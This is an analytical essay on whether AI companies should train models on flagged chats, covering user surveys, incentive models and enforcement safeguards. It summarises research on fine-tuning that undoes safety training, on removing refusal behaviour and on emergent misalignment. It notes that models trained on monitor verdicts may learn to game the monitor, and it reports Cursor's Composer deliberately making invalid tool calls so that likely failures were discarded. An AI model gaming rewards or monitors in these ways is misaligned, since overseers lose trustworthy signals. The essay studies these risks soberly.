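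Training on harmful examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The programmer's session also includes some help with an attack, so training on the whole session might damage a company's model. The company therefore has a practical reason, besides privacy, to avoid carelessly including flagged chats in general training.

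### Whether safety training can be kept separate

A safety-training rule makes sense only if safety training is reasonably distinct from capability training. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, is the best-known paper to question this distinction. It compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined score for general capability. Several supposed safety measures, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, correlated closely with capability, so a developer could make a model more capable and present the result as progress on safety. Other measures, such as resistance to jailbreaks, were much less closely related to capability.

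The study compared finished models, so it does not show that training on safety data makes a model more capable. Capable models could instead do better on safety tests because they understand the questions. One could also accept the correlation but argue that it matters little, since a model that makes fewer medical errors is safer even if the improvement came from general training. But a company shouldn't be able to use that argument to avoid a limit on reuse, because nearly any training makes a model less likely to make some mistake.

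*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, is one of several later attempts at a better measure. It separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A company could use such a measure to show that its training had improved honesty, not just knowledge.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found that one simple pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each model refused. Removing the pattern stopped most refusals and had little effect on other abilities. This fits the WildTeaming result and suggests that whether a model refuses is fairly separate from what it knows, so teaching it to refuse need not teach it much else.

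The separation is weaker in the other direction, since capability training can weaken safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and that even benign data weakened it somewhat. A company will therefore sometimes need to do new safety training after capability training.

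These results support a safety-training rule for narrow uses. A company can train a classifier, or teach a model to refuse a recognisable kind of attack, without making its main model noticeably better at coding. The distinction between safety training and capability training is much less reliable when the aim is judgement, such as telling a break-in from an authorised security test, and it disappears if engineers train on the full session. A workable rule would therefore have to limit the stated purpose, the messages engineers may use, and what they may train the model to produce. Comparing the model's coding and reasoning scores before and after training would show whether the model learned more than intended.

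Training a model on its monitor's verdicts makes the monitor a weaker independent check, even when the goal is safety, because the model may learn to get favorable verdicts without becoming safer.

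## What users expect and how they react to reuse

Reuse could also weaken monitoring. If users become more guarded once they learn that a flagged chat can train a commercial model, the company will see less of the behavior it monitors for. Surveys show that many users know little about training on chats and dislike the idea when asked, but few act on it. No published study seems to test whether training on chats lowers trust more than monitoring already does.

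### What users know

The largest detailed survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these users, 54% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, and only 14% knew they could opt out.

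*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found much higher awareness among 211 UK residents who used a chatbot at least monthly: 76% had heard that companies train on chats, and 29% knew about the opt-out. Wording probably explains part of the difference. Malki and colleagues explained model training at the start, then described a scenario and asked whether people had heard of it. People recognise a practice more easily than they recall it unprompted.

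It is hard to tell whether awareness has grown since. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a June 2026 survey of 1,944 US adults, found that 53% were unaware or unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chatbot service, so it benefits from such figures.

Fewer people know that staff may read their chats. Only 40% of users in the study by Malki and colleagues had heard of this. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users about it in the interface.

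Many people also misunderstand what opting out does. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings screen and asked what the training switch would do. Just over half correctly answered that it would stop future training but leave what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from their past chats, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

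None of these surveys asked about flagged chats or Anthropic's safety exception. But Grosse and Ebert found that about 28% of the users who answered had tried to get a chatbot to do something it had refused to do. Their reasons were divided about equally between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. One user was writing a book with a gory scene. Some flagged chats therefore probably come from people who don't think they misused the chatbot.

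### Why the setting matters

Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, helps predict how users would react to reuse. It holds that information always moves within a setting with its own norms, and that a use violates privacy when it breaks those norms. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, although the information is the same. The theory describes each flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or confidentiality. A change in any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification.

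Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, apply the theory to chats that AI companies report to the police. They follow a chat from the original conversation through automated detection, staff review and referral to its use in court. At each stage they ask how far it has moved from the original conversation, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards of both. They start from the position that a company should use a chat only to answer the user unless it can justify another use, which is an ethical choice and not a finding about what users think.

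The same method works for training. A reviewer who checks whether the woman in Lyon is in danger is responding to what she wrote about hurting herself. Training a classifier on her chat still uses it for safety, although engineers may now store it as an example for months or years. Training a general model on it changes the purpose to product development, and also changes the recipient if the model repeats her words to a stranger.

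The theory therefore suggests that most people would accept the review, be less comfortable with the classifier, and object most to the general model. It also suggests that people who had opted out would react especially badly, because they wrote their chats on the understanding that the company would not train on them.

### An experiment that varied the purpose

The best available test only partly supports these predictions. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users to rate, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it was for someone to share their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios. Seven details varied randomly across the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose, whether the user had been asked for consent, and whether personal details had been removed.

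| Change to the scenario | Effect on the rating, in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.2 | Yes |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −0.4 | No |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | Yes |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | Yes |
| Purpose is training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.4 | No |
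| Purpose is studying AI's risks to society, instead of improving users' experience with AI | +0.4 | No |

Participants rated reuse for training future models less than one point below reuse for studying AI's risks. This suggests that users don't care a great deal about the difference between capability training and safety research. The safeguards mattered slightly more. Even with consent requested, names removed and everything else at the study's baseline, the estimated rating was 41, below the neutral midpoint.

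Unlike the reuse of flagged chats, all of the scenarios involved sharing conversations with another organisation. Participants may have disliked the sharing so much that its purpose hardly mattered. None of the scenarios involved a user who had refused consent, so the study can't show how people would react to an exception to their opt-out.

The analysis is also in some doubt. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests how well language models can simulate people's privacy choices, describes the ratings from this study as varying sharply with recipient and purpose. The regression by Tran and colleagues is better evidence because it gives an estimate for each factor. But their results table repeats some of the recipient figures in the country rows, which looks like a copying error, so the ratings are worth reanalysing.

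Other answers in the same survey fit the theory better. Participants were willing to let chatbots use their chat history to personalize their answers (average score 63 out of 100). They were roughly neutral about using it to improve search results (48) and opposed to using it for content moderation on their social media (33), even though moderation is partly a safety purpose. They seem to have been more comfortable when the data stayed in the product where they typed it.

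### Opt-outs and defaults

Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 users, of whom only 15 (7%) had opted out of training. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 11%. Lack of awareness explains only part of the low rate, because about three-quarters of those who knew about the opt-out had not used it.

A much smaller survey suggests that people may act once someone points out the setting to them. According to a summary of Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move*, an online community surveyed 117 ChatGPT users and found that 71% were unhappy about their data being used for training. Of those, 40% (about 28% of all respondents) turned the setting off immediately. The evidence is weak because members of one community may be unusually interested in privacy and a member supplied the figures.

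Inconvenient settings also discourage people from opting out. At the time of the interview study *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), ChatGPT users could opt out of training with a switch that also disabled their chat history, or with a form linked from a help article. Several participants were unwilling to lose their history, and one assumed that a form so hard to find would be complicated. Some wanted to choose for each conversation, as they would with a browser's incognito mode. Participants in the study by Malki and colleagues also suggested a training setting that they could change during a conversation. The programmer in the earlier example could then have contributed the debugging and kept other chats private.

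The wording of a survey question can make the same public look content or hostile. Noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which noyb commissioned as part of its campaign against Meta's training plans. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had heard of those plans. Only 9% of the users surveyed by Malki and colleagues were quite or very concerned about companies training on chats. The two surveys covered different countries and different kinds of data, but both results can be accurate if most people neither want training nor worry much about it. The default setting largely decides what happens to such people's data.

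No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned chatbot users to opt-in or opt-out training, so the size of the default's effect on their choices is unknown. A company could easily measure it by giving new users different defaults.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) asked some participants in a bargaining game whether their decisions could be used to train an AI. Most agreed, and most chose not to read how the AI would use their decisions. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one. A rule requiring separate consent might therefore still bring in plenty of data, but much of the consent would be poorly informed, and longer notices would not fix that. However, people may be more careful with a chat about their health than with their moves in a game.

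### Whether people hold back

Monitoring can discourage people from looking things up. The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia, which found that views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance. Page views can't show why any particular reader stayed away, and people may fear a government more than they fear a chatbot company.

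Some chatbot users withhold sensitive information. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their free time said they never entered it, and another 13% said they always edited it out. Some users who answered open questions from Malki and colleagues said that withholding information made the chatbot's answers less useful. But neither study compared people who knew about monitoring or training with people who did not, so this caution could come from a fear of hackers or from ordinary reserve.

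In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Some of them may confide only because they don't know who can see their chats. Just 25% of respondents knew that courts or law enforcement could obtain chats with a subpoena.

News about monitoring could make people more cautious about what they tell AI models. Cheon and colleagues describe a Florida woman whom police arrested in September 2026 after she told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office and Anthropic reported her. They also describe an account that OpenAI suspended in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, without telling the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The arrest might discourage some people from confiding violent thoughts, while the killings might persuade others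 that monitoring is worth its drawbacks. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### Heavy use despite concern

Chatbot use has grown quickly even though many people distrust AI companies. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although a change in the question makes the 2026 figure less comparable with earlier ones. Pew's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), based on the same survey of 5,119 adults, found that 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% thought it would make it more secure. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 59% distrusted AI companies.

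In a survey of ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 35% for financial advice.

A company could reasonably take this as evidence that reuse will not drive many customers away. King and colleagues found that six large US developers already trained on chats by default, and growth has continued. Continued growth is weaker evidence that users approve. Some participants told Malki and colleagues that they had given up on privacy, and one said that people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". An employee whose firm uses a chatbot, or a student whose classmates all do, may also feel they have little choice.

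Some users are happy to share their chats. Mireshghallah (2024) describes WildChat, a collection of a million chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A company that wanted chats for capability training could make a similar offer, but it would attract people with less to hide or less money to spend, so their chats might not be typical.

### Whether training adds to the effect of monitoring

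Survey answers suggest that people worry more about someone reading their chats than about a model learning from them. Malki and colleagues described ten practices and risks to their participants, including these:

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read chats | 40% | 25% |
| The authorities use chats as evidence | 46% | 29% |
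| Information stays in the model after deletion | 52% | 30% |
| The company sells insights about a user's health to advertisers | 39% | 52% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats | 52% | 63% |

If these answers are a good guide, a user who already accepts that staff may read a flagged chat would not be much more upset to learn that the company also trains on it. But participants were over three times as likely to be concerned about information staying in a model as about training, even though it stays there because of training. They may have worried less about training partly because it sounds abstract. They were also much more worried about commercial uses that could harm them, and capability training is a commercial use, whether or not it could harm them. One of the study's authors works at Google, which trains on chats, but the published figures are detailed enough for readers to draw their own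 conclusions.

The bargaining experiments come closer to separating the two effects. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes an earlier series in which participants divided small sums of money. The researchers told some of them that their decisions would teach an AI to play, and those participants held out for fair shares more often, even when it cost them money. The researchers recorded everyone's decisions, so recording alone can't explain the difference. In the 2026 experiments, only people who chose to read about the training behaved differently, though they may already have differed from the rest.

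These experiments show that knowing about training can change people's behaviour even when someone is already watching, but not that it lowers their trust. The participants had nothing private to hide and seem to have been trying to teach the AI good behaviour.

A proper test would randomly assign people to versions of the same chatbot with different rules for their data:

1. The service deletes each chat after answering.
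2. It monitors chats and uses flagged ones only for enforcement.
3. It also trains a misuse classifier on flagged chats.
4. It trains both the classifier and its general model on flagged chats.
5. It does the same as the fourth version, but trains the general model only on chats from users who specifically agree.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of monitoring. Comparing the second and fourth would show the added effect of training, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether users care if the training is for safety or capability. The researchers would have to follow the rules they announced, so they would probably need to run their own chatbot on an open model. They would measure trust, how often people raised subjects such as health, and how many were still using the service a month later. Software could record only the subject of each chat, to avoid adding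 more monitoring.

With about 500 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of five points out of 100, if trust ratings varied as widely as the privacy answers Tran and colleagues collected. Changes in behaviour would be harder to detect, and noticing a fall from 47% to 42% in the share of people who discuss their health would take about 1,500 people in each group. The researchers should also analyse everyone they assigned to a group, including those who never read the notice, because a real policy would affect those people too.

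A cheaper first step would be to repeat the scenario study with flagged chats that never leave the company, and to include users who had opted out. If people rated enforcement and capability training about the same even then, it would be hard to oppose reuse on the ground that it damages trust.

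## What each rule gives AI companies reason to do

A rule on reuse affects monitoring even if users never hear of it, because it changes what a company gains by flagging a chat, storing it and paying for the search. Three simple mathematical models illustrate this, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. They therefore show the direction of an incentive but not its strength in practice.

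### Flagging too much or too little

Suppose a chatbot handles a million chats, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Most of the flagged chats are harmless because so few chats are abusive. The company could loosen the classifier to catch 97% of the abusive chats, but it would then wrongly flag 5% of the others.

| | Stricter classifier | Looser classifier |
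|---|---|---|
| Abusive chats flagged | 900 | 970 |
| Harmless chats flagged | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| All flagged chats | 10,890 | 50,920 |
| Harmless share of flagged chats | 92% | 98% |

Loosening the classifier catches 70 more abusive chats and adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 570 for each extra catch. That could be worthwhile if the abuse is work on a biological weapon, but not if it is spam. But if the company can train on flagged chats even when users have opted out, as Anthropic's safety exception allows for some purposes, every false alarm involving such a user gives it more training material. Even if nobody plans to collect data this way, employees who want a looser threshold then have another argument for it.

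The company has little reason to loosen the classifier while most users leave training on, but more reason as more of them opt out. Malki and colleagues found that 7% of the chatbot users they surveyed had opted out. At that rate, loosening the classifier would add about 2,800 chats to the 930,000 that the company could already train on, an increase of 0.3%. If 70% of users opted out, the company could already train on 300,000 chats, and loosening the classifier would add about 28,000 more, an increase of 9%.

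False alarms also cost money, which gives companies a reason to limit them. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, the looser classifier would add over 1,300 hours of work. That reason is weakening as companies increasingly give the first review to software.

Nothing in either company's documents or the press coverage of the retention dispute suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has loosened a classifier to obtain training data. Anthropic has treated false alarms as a fault to fix, telling business customers in September that human reviewers add value partly by "clearing false positives". But outsiders would find it hard to check whether either company has loosened a classifier. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither has disclosed its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the million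 public conversations that Zheng and colleagues collected, close to the looser classifier's rate. This is not evidence of over-flagging, because a site for trying out chatbots probably attracts more provocative prompts than an office does.

A strict rule can create the opposite incentive. If flagged chats are removed from capability training, the company loses 1.1% of its chats with the stricter classifier and 5.1% with the looser one, which gives it a slight reason to miss abuse. The incentive disappears only if the user's own setting decides whether a chat is used for capability training, even when the chat is flagged.

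### Keeping logs for longer

Old logs are less useful for safety than new ones, because most investigations concern recent activity. Suppose the safety value of keeping a log on day *t* is 100 × 2^(−t/10), so that it halves every ten days. If each day of storage costs 12.5, including security and the risk of a leak, the value falls to the cost on day 30, and the company does better by deleting the log from then on.

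If the log also has a training value of 15 a day, keeping it is always worth more than 15 a day and costs 12.5, so the company never gains by deleting it. Smaller training values only delay deletion, until around day 37 at 5 a day and around day 53 at 10 a day.

Anthropic fits this pattern, storing data much longer when it has permission to train on it. When it introduced opt-out training in 2025, it extended storage to five years for users who allowed training and left it at 30 days for those who did not. It gave model development and safety improvements as reasons for the extension. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme through which businesses can volunteer their programming sessions for training. Anthropic keeps those sessions for up to two years, even if the business leaves the scheme. The five-year and two-year periods may partly reflect how long it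 takes to develop a model.

The model probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping data, because it assumes that training value never declines. Some training methods need fresh data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions to its answers. Cursor wants those answers to come from the same version of the model that it is training, because older data makes training harder and can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If the training value of 15 also halved every ten days, deletion would be the better choice from day 32, only two days later than without training. Data for other uses loses value more slowly. For example, a bug and its repair make a good programming exercise for years.

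The June rule on 30-day logs for Anthropic's strongest models is the best available test of whether safety was a pretext for collecting training data. Anthropic has denied that the rule was "motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data", and its later conduct supports the denial. It designed a replacement that lets customers hold the logs, which a company seeking training data would have had little reason to do. The day after OpenAI's announcement in August, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic's change had been in the works for months, so it was not simply a reply to OpenAI. This case gives little support to the suspicion that safety was a pretext, though nobody can know what Anthropic would have done with the logs if customers had accepted the rule without complaint.

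### Paying for monitoring

The best argument for reuse is that it could fund monitoring that would not otherwise happen. Suppose monitoring costs a company 10 and is worth 7 to it, through fewer scandals, lawsuits and stolen accounts. Monitoring may be worth far more to the people it protects, but the company would lose 3, so it doesn't monitor. If the company can also use the records for training worth 5, the total benefit is 12 and the company gains 2 by monitoring. In this case, a strict rule on reuse would also reduce protection.

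This result depends on how users react. If the training made them more guarded, monitoring might be worth only 4 to the company, and the total would fall to 9. The subsidy would also steer monitoring towards the wrong conversations. A company that monitors for the sake of training data has more reason to watch people whose chats make good training data, such as programmers, than to watch for a teenager in distress.

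A law could also close the gap by requiring monitoring, or by making the company pay for harm that monitoring would have prevented. If that liability added 4 to the value of monitoring, the benefit would be 11 and the company would monitor without training on anyone's chats.

The largest companies don't seem to need the subsidy. OpenAI monitors its API traffic while promising not to train on it by default. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for monitoring logs that customers hold, and has promised not to train on enterprise data without permission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, says the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. However, business customers pay for their service, and monitoring a free chatbot may be harder to justify commercially.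 The argument is also more plausible for a small firm that runs someone else's model on thin margins. The companies' announcements about retention don't include the cost of monitoring, so we can't tell how many firms are in the position the model describes.

### Learning from real failures

Defenders of reuse can also argue that a model stays less safe if its developer may not train it on its real failures, because real chats contain mistakes that engineers didn't think to include in artificial examples. Cursor's experience supports this. The company trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments, but Jackson and colleagues report that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

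Cursor also reports a problem caused by leaving some failures out of Composer's training. Composer edits code by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

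Something similar could happen with flagged chats. If a company trained a model on users' reactions but excluded every flagged chat, training would never penalise what the model did in those chats, so behaviour that tended to get a chat flagged could escape correction. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the problem arises only because the company trains on live chats. The risk is a good reason to let flagged chats serve as examples of what to avoid, as a safety-training rule would, but it does not justify using the rest of those chats to teach programming.

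The argument is harder to answer when a dangerous mistake comes from ignorance. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the chatbot misses a serious interaction, and a reviewer flags the answer. Teaching the model more pharmacology would make it both safer and more capable. A company could often avoid the problem by using the chat only to discover the gap, then training on textbooks or new examples written by its staff. Even a monitoring-only rule might permit this if its text made clear that "investigation" includes finding out what went wrong. But for rare mistakes that depend on how people phrase things, a staff-written example may be a poor substitute for the real chat.

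### The four rules under the models

Applied to the three models, the four rules reward different conduct:

| Rule | Flagging | Keeping logs | Paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring-only | Slight reason to flag too little, if a flag removes a chat from other training | Delete from day 30 | Does not pay |
| Safety-training | The same, though borderline chats are useful for training the classifier | Delete somewhat later | Pays if safety training is worth more than 3 |
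| Separate-consent | No effect, if one consent covers flagged and ordinary chats | Never delete chats from people who agree | Pays if more than 60% agree |
| General-reuse | Reason to flag too much, if flagged chats escape the opt-out | Never delete | Pays |

The 60% figure is based on the assumption that all the value of reuse comes from capability training and rises in proportion to the number of people who agree. Fewer people would need to agree if safety training also had some value.

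A separate-consent rule looks best in this comparison, but it gives companies a reason to get consent with as little effort as possible. They might put the question in a sign-up screen that people click through, or ask an employer instead of its staff. In Anthropic's partner scheme, for example, an administrator joins on behalf of the organisation, and Anthropic informs the members but does not ask each of them.

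### What user data is worth

These incentives depend on how much developers gain from users' chats. Cursor has published some of the most specific figures. It collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the model and tests the result, all in about five hours. When it compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic, the model's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

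These gains are useful for a commercial product, but they are small, and it is unclear how much repeated rounds would add. They are gains in customer satisfaction, which is different from general skill at reasoning or research. Cursor also needs large batches because users' reactions are an unreliable sign of quality. In the flagging model, the looser classifier adds 39,960 harmless chats. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total about 400 million tokens, less than Cursor uses for one update. A large chatbot company handles far more than the model's million chats and would flag more harmless ones, but its supply of ordinary chats is larger in the same proportion.

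GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, also considers such data valuable. On April 24, 2026, it began training AI models on interactions with its Copilot coding assistant from individual users who had not opted out. GitHub said an earlier trial with Microsoft employees' data had led to "meaningful improvements", and that programmers had accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, but it gave no figures.

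According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations that share their API traffic with the company get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lower usage tiers. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a newsletter article, suggests using such price differences to estimate what the data is worth. The estimate would be rough, since free tokens also attract customers and cost OpenAI less than their list price. It would also be a poor guide to the value of flagged chats, because OpenAI tells these organisations not to share anything sensitive or confidential, and flagged chats are often both.

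Companies also have substitutes for users' chats. Holmes and Mann report in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* that Microsoft's leaders think they can develop coding models using code from its roughly 100,000 software engineers. An employer can tell its staff clearly what to keep out of the data, although employees may not feel free to refuse to let their work be used. A strict rule on flagged chats would probably be a minor handicap for a company with that many engineers and a bigger one for a start-up with forty employees.

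The public evidence therefore suggests that ordinary user data has moderate commercial value, at least for coding. The extra value of flagged chats is unmeasured but probably small. This weakens both the case for reusing them and the concern that companies will distort their monitoring to collect more of them.

### Pressure from rivals and customers

A company might accept a strict rule more readily if its rivals had to follow it too. GitHub defended its change partly by saying it "aligns with established industry practices", so each company that trains by default makes it easier for the next to do the same. Competitive pressure may be especially strong for programming data. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone. A company that believes this has a strong reason to want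 records of people writing and repairing code. It would then be most tempted to break a voluntary promise when the records were most valuable, but a law that applied to every company would at least remove the fear of falling behind.

Customers with bargaining power give companies a reason not to train on their data. GitHub exempted its business customers from the April change, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. Individual users of all three services have to opt out.

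The dispute over the 30-day logs shows that the same bargaining power can reduce monitoring. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft's restriction covered its employees' internal versions of Copilot while its lawyers examined the retention terms. Other Claude models stayed available because Anthropic did not keep data from them. Microsoft was by then training on its own employees' interactions with Copilot, so it evidently objected to another company holding such records, even for 30 days and with a promise not to train on them.

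Anthropic then relaxed the rule for eligible businesses. According to its page on the affected models, some products built on Claude can now offer zero data retention to their own business customers. Anthropic says it is working to extend this to more products. Each extension adds traffic that the company checks only one request at a time.

This is the clearest evidence that commercial pressure can lead a company to monitor less, but it does not support the claim that a ban on reuse would too. Anthropic was willing to monitor even though it had promised not to train new Claude models on the logs, and customers objected mainly to the storage.

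### Calling capability work safety work

A company that is allowed to train on flagged chats only for safety has a reason to describe more of its work as safety work. Some of these descriptions would be dishonest, such as when engineers train on a whole programming session and report it as refusal training. Many could be sincere, because many projects improve both safety and capability. GitHub, for example, told users that their data would help Copilot suggest "more accurate and secure" code, and the data probably would help with both.

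Benchmarks offer little protection against this. Scores on many safety tests rise with general capability, and *Safetywashing* found that they also rise with the amount of computation used in training. If a company had to show that training on flagged chats had improved safety, a better score on one of these tests would be weak evidence.

Of the purposes in Anthropic's exception, "safety research" is the easiest to apply too broadly. Engineers could truthfully say they were training a model on flagged programming chats to help the safety team, and the capabilities team could start using the same model a month later.

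Under a monitoring-only rule, a company gains nothing by calling its work safety training, because that would not make it legal. But the company does have a reason to relabel the data. Most services store each chat for several purposes, such as showing users their history. If the rule covered only the copy in the abuse log, engineers could train on the copy in the history database. A monitoring-only or safety-training rule therefore has to cover every copy of a chat. But companies search nearly all chats for abuse, so the rule might then cover almost every chat and turn a limit meant for safety data into a general limit on training.

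Under a general-reuse rule, a company has little to gain from calling capability work safety research, because the terms allow training for both. It would probably describe its work more honestly, but users would have less protection. A separate-consent rule also reduces the incentive to mislabel, though to a lesser extent, because engineers have a legal way to get the chats they want. For example, OpenAI can already obtain programming sessions from willing businesses in exchange for free tokens. A company with that option has less to gain from calling a coding project safety research.

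## How a ban on reuse can be enforced and checked

A company can get around a limit on reuse inside its own systems, where users can't see it. A company can also add safeguards at each step a chat takes from the user's screen to a finished model, and these can block a forbidden use or leave evidence of it.

### Two consent questions instead of one

Anthropic and OpenAI give consumers a single main training switch. A company could instead ask separately whether it may use a chat to get better at detecting and refusing misuse, and whether it may use the chat to make its models better at general tasks. A safety flag must not override a refusal of the second use. The company should store each answer with the chat, the date and the wording the user saw, because later systems can respect a refusal only if they can find it.

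Asking users separately for consent to safety training and to capability training stops a company from treating acceptance of its general terms as permission for everything. But someone planning a break-in is unlikely to agree to help train a safety classifier, so making safety training optional would remove many of the most useful examples and keep the harmless ones. It would probably be better to make only capability training optional and to tell users plainly that flagged chats may be used to train classifiers.

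Consent has other weaknesses. In bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues, most people agreed to AI training without reading how it would work. An employer may consent on behalf of its staff, and users cannot consent for clients whose details they type into a chat.

### Locking the stored records

If a company keeps flagged chats in a separate store, as Microsoft does for human review, it can deny training software the credentials to open it. An engineer who wanted the chats for a coding model would then have to request access or copy them deliberately. This prevents accidental reuse and makes it harder to pass off deliberate reuse as a mistake, but only if the company also restricts access to the copies in its chat history database.

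Deleting flagged chats quickly limits how many a company could misuse if it changed its policy. If it flags 10,000 chats a day and deletes them after 30 days, it holds 300,000 at any time. If it keeps them for two years, Anthropic's usual limit for flagged consumer chats, it holds 7.3 million. Deletion fails if the company forgets about backups or copies, as Digi did with its test database.

Access logs record who opened what. For the business data it keeps for 30 days, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read content, and records each access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers "cannot suppress or modify". Such logs commonly include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so if someone deletes an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. An administrator who controlled the whole log could still recalculate every later hash to hide a deletion, so the company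 should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider.

Even a perfect log of who opened a chat doesn't show what they did with it afterwards. Customer-held logs and keys reduce this problem for businesses, but consumers can't get them.

### Studying chats without reading them

Many employees need to know how people use a chatbot but have no need to read anyone's conversation. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this. As *Clio* (2024) and a later analysis, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), describe it, the tool works in five steps:

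1. A language model extracts "facets" from each chat, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Ordinary software computes simple facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. It then groups nearby embeddings into clusters.
3. Another model writes a summary of each cluster, and Clio filters out clusters that could expose individuals, such as very small ones.
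4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A user can start at "Writing assistance" and go down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy."
5. A model acting as auditor grades each summary for privacy from 1 (it contains names or places, for example) to 5 (it contains only general details).

The programmer's session might end up in a cluster about debugging network tools. An employee could see that such requests were becoming common without seeing the programmer's code.

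Anthropic has also let outsiders study usage without giving them transcripts. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR each studied about 250,000 consumer chats but received only aggregate results, which Anthropic later published as 2,077 rows of data. A coding model could learn very little from those rows, so there is little risk that sharing them would help train more capable models.

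Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, which they don't always do. *CLIOPATRA* examines how to extract private information from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for leaks in cluster summaries. A minimum cluster size is a weak defence against a determined attacker. Someone who guessed what a victim was discussing could open many accounts and send enough similar chats to reach the minimum, creating a cluster in which only the victim's chat was real.

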